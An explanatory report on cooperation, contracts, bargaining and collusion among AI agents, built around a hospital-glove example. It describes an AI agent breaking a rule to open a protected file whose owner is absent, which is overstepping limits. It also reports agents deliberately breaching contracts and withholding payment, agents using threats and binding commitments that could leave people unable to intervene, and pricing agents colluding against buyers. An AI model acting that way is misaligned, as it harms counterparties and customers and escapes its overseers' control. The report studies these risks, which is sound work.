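Tewolde and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why cooperation can be stable with these devices. If a combination of actions would leave every player better off than in some equilibrium of the original game, players with a mediator or a contract can obtain those better payoffs in equilibrium. The same is true of repetition and the fuller form of reputation if future rounds are likely enough. The new equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning it doesn't rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

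The proof for contracts works backwards from the last decision. Under a contract with a large enough payment, every player does best by cooperating. Knowing this, each player prefers accepting the contract to rejecting it, so each votes for it and therefore has reason to propose it. If the group ends up with any other contract, everyone rejects it and defects, which is also a best reply to the others' choices.

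As with the folk theorem for programs, the proof doesn't rule out worse equilibria, including the one in which everyone rejects every contract and defects.

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the agents wrote down. The agent's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium were by far the most common. Hardly any agent mentioned social norms or unequal payoffs. If these explanations are accurate, the agents kept the agreements out of self-interest and did not treat the agreements themselves as reasons to comply.

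The instructions told the agents to care only about their own points, so the experiment was set up to find this kind of behaviour. Agents with other instructions might cooperate without a device, or might refuse a contract they thought unfair. Three plays per combination are also too few to compare two models reliably in a particular game. The software enforced every contract without error or cost, which real enforcers cannot do.

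### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that language models become less cooperative when they reason before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reported 100 trials of each of several single-round games. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of prisoner's dilemmas and 96% of public goods games, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16% and 20%, respectively.

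The researchers reproduced much of this difference within a single model. When they made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Results varied more among other developers' models. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning reduced cooperation from 96% to 3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 100% to 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated only 3% of the time even without reasoning.

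Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. But all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, against 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. GPT-4o cooperated less as the number of o1 agents in its group rose. In separate games, o1 chose 59% of the time to pay to punish someone who had mistreated a third party, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

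In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation themselves. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without these powers. The instructions gave the agents no goal. The researchers counted an agent as free-riding if it contributed a quarter or less of its tokens. The four ordinary models never did this. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini did so 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. The rate for o3-mini ranged from 0% to 30%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

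The ordinary models maintained cooperation differently from people. People in an earlier experiment with the same design punished more often than they rewarded, whereas the ordinary models mostly rewarded and GPT-4o never punished. The models' cooperation seems to have come mostly from a habit of contributing, which protects a group only until somebody exploits it.

Defection is the correct choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, if only the points matter, so defecting there does not show that reasoning makes models selfish. The results are more worrying in repeated games, where the reasoning models earned less than the others because they failed to cooperate.

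Whether a newer model reasons does not reliably predict whether it cooperates. In *CoopEval*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected without a device, but so did Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini 3 Flash that did not reason. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's models.

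These agents cooperated more than those in *CoopEval* partly because they usually met the same partner for several rounds. Affonso's sample prompt also explains the rules without telling the model to be selfish. The last of the ten rounds is the most revealing because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Its written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit, as one would expect of an agent that treats a norm as a reason. But Affonso points out that it may not have thought through what a final round implies.

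*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with older models that did not reason. The reasoning models responded more strongly to their partner's strategy. In a game where cooperating was in each player's own interest, they cooperated every time, while the older models did not. So reasoning seems to make models more sensitive to incentives in general, which raises or lowers cooperation depending on whether it benefits the player.

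Reasoning isn't the only cause of defection, however. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less as it saw more past rounds, even when it answered without reasoning.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

If reasoning agents follow incentives, they should break contracts that no one enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was told to maximise its own utility and acted as either the customer or the supplier of a catering business under an 11-week contract, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. In the main tests, the other party was a program that kept the contract until it detected a breach and then stopped dealing.

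The language-model agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it typically waited until it had received all the goods and then withheld the final payment. This is what the Foole recommends, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out ahead because nobody could punish it.

Breaches were about as common when the contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain them. An analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then decided that losing those payments would cost less than continuing to deliver.

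When Sajja and Zimmermann told the agents not to breach first, or told them that they would deal with the same party again, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents usually earned less as a result. The hospital could therefore instruct its purchasing agent to keep contracts, but it would lose money unless suppliers could see the instruction and preferred to deal with agents that had it.

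### Contracts as code and in plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) lets agents write enforceable contracts for a longer game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each has two green chips for neutral squares. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip left over, but scores nothing without reaching it.

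Players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but a player may then refuse to pay or run out of chips. A player who needs no more help has little reason to keep such a promise.

The researchers paired each of six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a copy of itself and instructed every agent to be selfish. Without contracts, the agents broke 32% of their promises on average, but the rate varied from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B. GPT-4.1 broke 23%.

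In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract about who would supply the chips for which squares. In the code version of the contract, a separate language model turned their agreement into a structured list, and the game transferred the chips automatically. In the plain-language version, the game kept the negotiation unchanged, and the separate model decided, as each move came up, whether the agreement covered it. A third type of contract divided the points players earned for finishing.

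| | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% |
| Contract on squares, in code | 0.89 | 79% |
| Contract on squares, in plain language | 0.75 | 57% |
| Contract on points, in code | 0.78 | 62% |

Only the code contracts on squares made a substantial difference, and they helped most when one partner was unreliable. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other's chips. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept only 6% of its promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a code contract, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5, so Qwen also scored higher when it could not break its promises.

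On half of the 80 boards, the red player could finish alone and the blue player could not. With code contracts, the weaker blue player scored 68% more than without any contract, while the stronger red player's score did not change significantly. The stronger player had little to gain from supplying chips for the weaker player's moves, because each chip it handed over lowered its score by 5 points. It could come out ahead only if the weaker player supplied chips for some of its moves in return or gave it a share of the points.

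Mutual benefit was rare when measured against the no-interaction baseline, which here is what each player could score without trading. On the unequal boards, the players never both beat this baseline without a contract. They both beat it in 6% of games with code contracts on squares, and in 10% with contracts on points. Trust was part of the problem. When the players could swap chips on the spot and didn't have to rely on promises, both beat the baseline in 20% of games even without a contract.

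Contracts on points let the stronger player use its position more directly. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, with nothing in return. In tests with GPT-4.1, the stronger player gained a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

These models were older and mostly smaller than the best ones available in 2026. Except for GPT-4.1, each played every board only once under each type of contract, so the ranking of individual models is less reliable than the large difference between code and plain-language contracts.

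### What a contract leaves out

Players with plain-language contracts treated a partial agreement as if it settled everything. Players in both versions reached similar agreements, covering about 1.3 squares each on boards where each needed help with two, so they had to arrange the rest as they went along. But those with plain-language contracts proposed less than half as many further deals, and when they declined a deal, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason. Errors by the separate model do not explain why these contracts failed, since it made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved.

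Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Sajja and Zimmermann distinguish two ways this happens. The terms may leave a choice open, as when the hospital orders 10,000 gloves a month and the contract doesn't mention sizes. Or events may make the terms impossible to meet, as when a flood closes the manufacturer's factory.

The parties can cover some of these events with contingency clauses. A clause might let the manufacturer supply gloves of equal value, make up the shortfall next month, or accept a lower payment. But each clause takes effort to negotiate, and nobody can list every possible event. The enforcer may also be unable to check whether an event happened. In the catering experiment, only the supplier could see its stock and how much food had spoiled, so it could have blamed a deliberate shortfall on bad luck.

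The catering agents hardly ever wrote such clauses unless the researchers prompted them to. They did well when prices and deliveries were predictable. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that were expected to leave both parties better off than no deal. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better. When prompted, the agents included more clauses, but these made the contracts barely more complete and no easier to fulfil.

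Writing a contract as code makes enforcement more certain, but it also fixes the response to events that nobody foresaw. In CT-Bench, a player that had promised a chip under a code contract and had none left when it was due scored zero for the whole game, even if it had miscounted. A human judge could distinguish a mistake from fraud. Contracts in plain language allow such judgment, and people often choose vague terms such as "reasonable notice" on purpose, so that someone can later apply them to the facts. Whoever interprets the terms then has power over both parties. If a language model interprets them, each party has an incentive to find wording that will sway it.

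The hospital and the manufacturer could put prices and delivery dates into code and leave disputes about quality to a human arbitrator. A manufacturer's agent that looks for profitable breaches would then make the gloves thinner while still delivering the right number on the right day.

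## Which agreement? Dividing the gains

Bill and Rose have only one agreement worth making, so they have no terms to argue about. Most bargains offer a choice. Suppose the hospital's agent and the manufacturer's agent must settle price, delivery dates and quality together, and neither party gains anything if they fail to agree. Let h be the hospital's gain and m the manufacturer's. The best agreements they could reach lie on the curve

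m = 10 − h²/10.

Either party can gain 10 if the other gains nothing. The hospital's first gains reduce the manufacturer's gain only slightly, perhaps because the manufacturer hardly cares which day it delivers, but further gains reduce it more steeply. Every agreement between the two ends of the curve benefits both parties relative to the disagreement point of 0 each, which is also the no-interaction baseline here. But moving along the curve increases one party's gain and reduces the other's.

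### Two rules for the same bargain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is h(10 − h²/10), which is largest when 10 − 3h²/10 = 0. The hospital gains about 5.77 and the manufacturer about 6.67.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Each party's maximum is the most it could gain from an agreement that left the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. The parties choose the best agreement that gives each the same fraction of its maximum. Both maximums are 10 in this case, so h must equal m. Solving h = 10 − h²/10 gives each party about 6.18.

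Gauthier reached the same division in *Morals by Agreement* with a rule he called minimax relative concession. Each party first claims its maximum, then concedes part of it. Its relative concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up, and the parties choose the agreement that minimizes the larger relative concession. Under Nash's solution, the hospital gives up 42% and the manufacturer 33%. At 6.18 each, both give up 38%, and moving in either direction would raise one party's concession. With two parties and the same starting point, Gauthier's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule always give the same division.

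Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list two other common rules, which also give definite answers here:

| Rule | What it selects | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The highest total gain | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Nash | The highest product of gains | 5.77 | 6.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal shares of each party's maximum | 6.18 | 6.18 |
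| Egalitarian | The highest gain for whoever gains less | 6.18 | 6.18 |

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require gains to be measured in a common unit. If the manufacturer recorded its gains in pence and the hospital in pounds, each of these rules would select a different agreement than before, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would select the same one. Two companies can both count in pounds, but an agent that counts lives saved and one that counts acres of forest have no obvious way to compare their gains.

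Choosing between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky is harder, because each has a consequence that looks unfair. Suppose a regulator forbids any agreement worth more than 8 to the hospital. Neither side was proposing one, and Nash's solution does not change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the hospital's maximum, which is now 8, so the hospital's gain falls from 6.18 to 5.54.

Nash's solution can leave one party worse off when the options improve. Suppose two parties can have (10, 0), (7.5, 7.5), (0, 10) or any lottery among them. Nash's solution gives each party 7.5. If an agreement worth (10, 7) is added, Nash's solution selects it because it has the highest product of the two parties' gains, and the second party loses half a point. Kalai and Smorodinsky designed their rule to avoid this, and it would give both parties about 7.69. Reasonable people, including the developers who decide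 which rule to build into an agent, can disagree about which fault is worse.

### When each side insists on its own rule

The hospital prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky, which gives it 0.41 more, and the manufacturer prefers Nash, which gives it 0.49 more. Both are defending a respectable principle, but if the hospital insists on 6.18 and the manufacturer on 6.67, no agreement satisfies both, and each gets 0 over a difference of less than half a point.

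Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They argue that research on cooperation among learning agents has mostly overlooked it, because games like the prisoner's dilemma have one obvious cooperative outcome. Some bargaining problems have an obvious answer too. If one friend prefers a Bach concert and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together, they can toss a coin. Suppose instead that Bach is worth 4 to one friend and 1 to the other, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. An impartial person could recommend Bach because it gives the highest total, Stravinsky because it is better for whoever gains less, or a coin toss because it gives the highest product of the two friends' average gains.

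The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them, as two companies might deploy agents that had never met. They used two learning methods. One takes account of how the other agent will learn. The other is an elaborate form of tit for tat, which learns to cooperate according to a chosen rule of fairness and punishes departures from it. Separately trained agents cooperated well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the lopsided concert game and a lopsided version of the Coin Game, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same rule and much worse when they had learned different ones. In the lopsided Coin Game, the tit for tat agents sometimes treated a partner's different fairness rule as cheating and punished it.

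As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. Before punishing a partner, the agent checks whether the partner is following some other fair rule. If so, it picks again at random from its own set. In the concert game, pairs then failed to coordinate only if their sets had no rule in common.

Flexibility has a price, however. An agent that accepts either rule will end up following the one its partner insists on. In the table, the hospital's gain comes first, and a coin toss decides if both parties are flexible:

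| | Manufacturer accepts either | Manufacturer insists on Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital accepts either | 5.98, 6.42 | 5.77, 6.67 |
| Hospital insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.18, 6.18 | 0, 0 |

If the hospital insists, it gains 0.20 when the manufacturer is flexible and loses 5.77 when the manufacturer isn't. Insisting is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting an inflexible manufacturer is below about 3.4%. The hospital should therefore be flexible, unless it can convince the manufacturer beforehand that it will always insist.

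In the experiments, every agent also knew the other's exact payoffs. A real manufacturer could overstate its costs, so two agents with the same rule might still disagree about what it requires.

### Haggling without a rule

Self-interested parties might settle on a division without any shared idea of fairness. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns making offers, and the deal loses value with each round of delay. Suppose they are dividing a sum of 1 that loses a tenth of its value each round. The party making the offer keeps a share x and gives the other what it could get by waiting. If the other party waited, it would make the next offer and keep x, which would be worth only 0.9x after the delay. So x = 1 − 0.9x, and x is about 0.53.

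As the rounds get shorter, the division approaches equal halves, which is also Nash's solution. Rubinstein's result gives Nash's rule a practical advantage over its rivals, since parties who care only about their own gains could reach it by haggling. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses the result as a benchmark for language-model agents.

But the equal division depends on equal patience. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 1% for the manufacturer and 10% for the hospital, the manufacturer can keep about 92% of the gains when it makes the first offer. An agent that costs almost nothing to run could haggle for weeks, longer than a hospital running out of gloves can wait.

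Language-model agents have so far divided gains less regularly than this theory predicts. The contract experiments in CT-Bench and *CoopEval* showed that an agent willing to cooperate can still sign away most of the gains, or even accept a loss. Counting every signed deal as a success would hide these outcomes. *PieArena* (2026) places language-model agents in realistic negotiations and includes the parties' outside options in its model, so an agent can also walk away.

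### Threats and the race to commit

All the rules except the utilitarian one measure gains from the disagreement point, so each party has a reason to change that point. Suppose the manufacturer threatens to swamp the hospital's ordering system with bogus requests if the talks fail. The attack would lower the hospital's payoff by 4 and the manufacturer's by 1. Nash's rule would then maximise (h + 4)(m + 1), and the solution would move from (5.77, 6.67) to about (4.87, 7.63), giving the manufacturer almost a full point more without it carrying out the attack.

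The hospital might doubt the threat, since carrying it out would leave the manufacturer worse off. The manufacturer therefore benefits if its agent cannot back down. An agent that can bind itself doesn't even need to threaten an attack. If the manufacturer's agent commits to reject any deal worth less than 9 to the manufacturer, and the hospital's agent learns of this in time, the hospital can get at most 3.16, which is still better than nothing. But the hospital's agent could also commit to demand 9 for its own side, and if both agents do this, there is no deal.

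Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described the competition this creates. He considered agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether somebody's past malice produced their current options. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it learns about, so each has reason to commit before it learns what the other has done. An agent can do this even if it commits a week after the other, by refusing to look at the other's commitments.

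The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepts that two agents with locked-in threats may have to carry both of them out, but disputes that agents are under so much pressure to commit quickly. This objection has some force, because a capable agent that stops to think will realise that the other side has the same incentive, and by the earlier calculation even a small chance of a clash makes insisting a mistake. But it applies only to agents that stop to think, and one hasty agent on each side is enough to produce a clash.

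Technology that helps agents cooperate can make this problem worse. If the hospital can read the manufacturer's program, it can verify a promise to cooperate, but it can also verify that the program will never accept less than 9. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for this reason. AI systems with this ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave people unable to intervene when the stakes are high.

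A waiting period might help. If commitments became binding only after a delay, each party could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But the parties would need to agree to the waiting period before either made a commitment that was binding immediately, and someone would have to enforce it.

### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier had a more direct answer to threats. He argued that, before bargaining begins, a party may not improve its own position by making others worse off than they would have been in its absence, except to avoid becoming worse off itself. He adapted this condition, the proviso, from John Locke's theory of property. Under the proviso, bargaining must start from the no-interaction baseline, and a party cannot use force or fraud to change that starting point. The parties then disregard the manufacturer's threat and divide their gains as if the disagreement point were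 still 0 each.

The proviso forbids robbery but permits hard bargaining. Suppose the hospital has run out of gloves and the manufacturer charges three times the usual price. The manufacturer hasn't made the hospital worse off, because the hospital would have no gloves if the manufacturer had never existed. Hume's surgeon could also demand a very high fee from the wounded man without breaking the proviso, although Gauthier's rule for dividing gains would limit what the surgeon could fairly charge.

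Gauthier argues that an agent that could profit from threats may still have reason to accept this limit, because an agreement obtained by force tends to need force to maintain it. In *Morals by Agreement* he imagined masters who offer to put away their whips if their slaves will go on serving them. Both sides would be better off than under slavery. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because only the whips made the offer attractive. A party that wants willing compliance therefore has reason to offer terms that don't depend on threats.

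Gauthier also argued that a constrained maximizer should keep only fair agreements, since someone willing to keep any agreement invites others to offer bad ones. The hospital can apply this to the bogus orders. If everyone knows its agent will refuse less than 5.77 even under threat, the manufacturer cannot raise its share by threatening and would lose 1 by attacking. But if the manufacturer doesn't believe this and has already bound itself to attack, the hospital ends up with −4 when it could have had 4.87.

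So the proviso can serve a party's interest, but only if others believe the party is committed to it. Such commitments can also clash, since two agents may disagree about what each would have had without the other, just as they may disagree about how to divide gains. Kokotajlo's consequentialist cannot treat the proviso as a reason, because it doesn't care how its options came about. And a party that can force others to perform, or no longer needs their cooperation, gains nothing by accepting the proviso.

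### Making conflict less costly

If agents cannot agree on a fair division, they might at least agree to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements for this purpose. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the agents play so that no party ends up worse off, however the agents would have played without the change.

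*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken. Two players choose whether to dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never do this unprompted, because swerving always gives it more. But 8 is the highest total available, so the second player could concede and the two could share the payoff.

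Before playing, they agree to hold a symbolic round first. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have committed to carry out real actions and payments that depend on what they wrote, so these symbolic choices now determine their payoffs:

| What they choose | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
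| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves in the real game and the first pays it 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which both actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12. This gives each player an average payoff of −2.

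Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither player's incentives have changed. In both the original game and its replacement, a player does better to dare if they think the probability that the other will dare is below 1/6. A clash is now much less harmful, but the players are no more willing to risk one. Both should therefore prefer the replacement, even if each privately expects the other to give way. But they might never agree on a fixed outcome such as both swerving, because a player who expects to get 5 won't accept 3.

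This reasoning assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume this in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). The assumption is plausible for an agent that calculates expected payoffs, but a language-model agent might dare more often when it risks −2 instead of −9, which would reduce the benefit.

Programs that read each other can get a similar result by renegotiating. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each program works out what the original programs would do together, and if the result is wasteful, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. In a military example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the parties bargain as before but accept the outcome of a simulated war if the talks fail. He also describes surrogate goals. A designer gives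 an agent an extra goal that the designer doesn't otherwise care about, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that goal. The agent makes the same concessions as before, but the designer loses little if someone carries out the threat.

To estimate how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Improvements were much more common, and worth more, when the players could also pay each other. Letting players discard some of their own payoff helped too. Sometimes the only way to help one player also helps the other so much that the game's structure changes, and discarding the excess restores it. If the players can also sell an outsider a bet on how their symbolic round will go, an improvement exists in almost any game in which the total payoff varies.

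Many games have several safe improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. They then face a new bargaining problem. Allowing payments tends to make it harder, because the players can also argue about who pays whom. The stakes are usually lower than in the original dispute, since any improvement is better for both players than none, but an agent that insists on its favourite can still prevent the players from adopting any of them.

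DiGiovanni considers it an advantage that these improvements don't shift bargaining power or require agents to agree on what is fair. This makes them easier for a strong party to accept, but it also leaves unfair divisions largely in place. A bully who always dares against someone who always swerves still gets 5, although the victim now gets 3 instead of 1. DiGiovanni also warns that agents or their human overseers may lock in commitments that rule out safe improvements before anyone proposes one.

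According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, sufficiently transparent agents can each secure at least the gain from the trade they like least. In Chicken without the option to concede, that would be 1 instead of −9. This doesn't help the hospital, though, because the trade it likes least gives it a gain of 0. The guarantee protects parties from a destructive fight but not from failing to make a deal.

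### Estimating what others would agree to

Agents often have to act before they can negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that in such cases an AI system should estimate what the people it affects would agree to, putting in only as much effort as the decision warrants. The proposal is based on a theory of human moral judgment that Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum set out in *Resource-rational contractualism*.

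Despite its name, the proposal is closer to what this report calls contractarianism. Levine and colleagues define a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties join because each expects to do better than it would with its best outside option. They add that the agreement must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, which rules out much of what Gauthier's proviso rules out.

Having the affected people negotiate is the most accurate method, but it takes the most time and effort. Simulating their negotiation takes less, and following an existing rule takes the least. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., and on New Year's Eve all the neighbours are at a party and want it to continue. An agent that only follows the rule would stop the party. An agent that simulates a negotiation would let it go on, because the rule exists to protect the neighbours and none of them object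 to the noise.

An agent should choose whichever method has the highest expected value of

(the product of everyone's gains) − (the cost of the method).

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the hospital and the manufacturer have a standing rule that gives each 6.18, for a product of 38.2. A perfect simulation would find Nash's solution, with a product of 38.5, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.3. But the formula is flawed because, unlike Nash's own rule, its result depends on the units used to measure each party's gains. If the hospital measured its gains in units half as large, the product would double while the cost of computing stayed the same, and a simulation that hadn't been worthwhile might become so. Somebody must therefore first decide how to weigh the parties' gains against the cost of computing.

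Levine and colleagues tested the proposal with 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a common rule. In one, the agent needed a protected file on a shared drive and couldn't reach the collaborator who owned it. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would have benefited only the rule-breaker, and only slightly. In the 120 hard ones, it would have benefited everyone, including the person the rule normally protected. The researchers told four models to decide by following rules, by simulating a negotiation, or by first choosing whichever of these methods suited the case. They also tried a prompt that asked only for a decision.

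All the methods did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, simulating a negotiation was nearly always right but used the most text, while following rules used little text but was often wrong. Models that chose their own method came in between on both accuracy and amount of text. The minimal prompt also did fairly well, and the smallest model, o4-mini, gained most from being able to choose.

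These results show that models can follow the instructions and save effort on simple cases. They are weaker evidence that simulated bargaining gives the right answers, because the researchers chose the correct answers and defined the correct answer to a hard case as the one a negotiation would produce. The researchers also told the agent who would benefit in each case. In practice, an agent seeking the file has an incentive to conclude that its owner would have consented, and the owner isn't there to object.

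A simulated negotiation can also reproduce the parties' real inequality, because an accurate simulation will give more to a party with a much better outside option. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* (2026), Gabriel and Franklin, who both worked on the 2025 proposal, suggest basing the method on impartial deliberation instead. An AI system would look for principles that the parties could accept from an impartial standpoint, rather than the deal they would strike. Gabriel had argued in an earlier talk at the University of Oxford that the way AI systems operate must be justifiable to those they affect, and that a fair process is the best source of principles where people disagree about values.

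*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) goes further in this direction by following Scanlon and treating simulated bargaining as an exchange of reasons. Each reason must concern how a principle would affect one individual and apply to anyone in that individual's position. The manufacturer's threat, "I can swamp your ordering system," has no effect because it doesn't count as an objection to a principle in this kind of exchange.

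Impartial deliberation deals with threats better than bargaining does, but it needs agents that are willing to deliberate impartially. A developer could train such an agent, and the people it affects would have good reason to want it, but the manufacturer would have less reason to buy it. The manufacturer can expect 7.63 if it has a believable threat and its agent bargains by Nash's rule, but only 6.67 if its agent gives up threats. It will accept the lower figure only if threatening its customers would cost it at least 0.96 in lost business.

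## Agreements that harm outsiders

A norm can benefit everyone who is party to it at the expense of people who are not. Suppose two manufacturers sell identical gloves to the hospitals in a city, which together buy 100 boxes a day. A box costs £4 to make, and each manufacturer can charge £10 or £8. At equal prices they share the sales equally, and otherwise the cheaper one gets them all. Each cell shows A's daily profit, B's daily profit and the hospitals' total bill, in pounds:

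| | B charges £10 | B charges £8 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges £10 | 300, 300 (bill 1,000) | 0, 400 (bill 800) |
| A charges £8 | 400, 0 (bill 800) | 200, 200 (bill 800) |

The manufacturers face a prisoner's dilemma with each other, in which £10 is the cooperative price. If they agree to charge it, they have formed a cartel. Each then makes £100 a day more than it would under competition, and the hospitals pay the extra £200.

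The devices that make agreements hold also work for cartels. If the chance of trading again the next day is at least 1/2, for example, the threat of going back to £8 is enough to keep both manufacturers' prices at £10. An agent that treats its agreements as reasons would go on charging £10 even when it could undercut in secret. The hospitals would be better off if the manufacturers' agents reasoned like the Foole and broke their agreement when they could gain by it.

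Gauthier's proviso doesn't clearly rule out the cartel either, for the same reason that it permits hard bargaining. The cartel leaves the hospitals worse off than they would be under competition, but not worse off than if they had no dealings with A and B. Even if only A were absent, B could charge £10 without competition.

### High prices without an agreement

Prices can rise even if nobody proposes a cartel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of its expected long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given what both programs had charged in the last round. It usually chose the price with the highest expected profit, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table with the result. Its only goal was its own profit, and it started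 with no knowledge of the market and no way to send messages.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. With two sellers, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. When the researchers had the programs give much less weight to future profits, average profits were only 16% of the way to the monopoly level, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was keeping prices high. But the programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down with typical settings.

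Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to make maximising its user's long-run profit its top priority, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was also a program. In one version they added that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability, and in the other that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

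Each version had 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first version, profits came close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without suspecting that it affected collusion. When the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. Fear of retaliation was therefore probably part of the cause. The main results held with the newer GPT-5.2.

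However, high prices don't prove that anyone is enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and watching how the other responded. Of nine language-model pricing agents given only prompts, one, GPT-5.2, punished the cut. It lowered its price by about as much as the first seller had, although only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. Some of the other agents seem to have misread the market. Qwen3-8B, for instance, set very different prices relative to the monopoly level when the researchers multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should make no difference.

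A hospital pays too much whether a supplier's agent overcharges by mistake or as part of a cartel. A competitor can win customers from the mistaken agent by charging less, but a cartel that punishes price cuts discourages competitors from trying.

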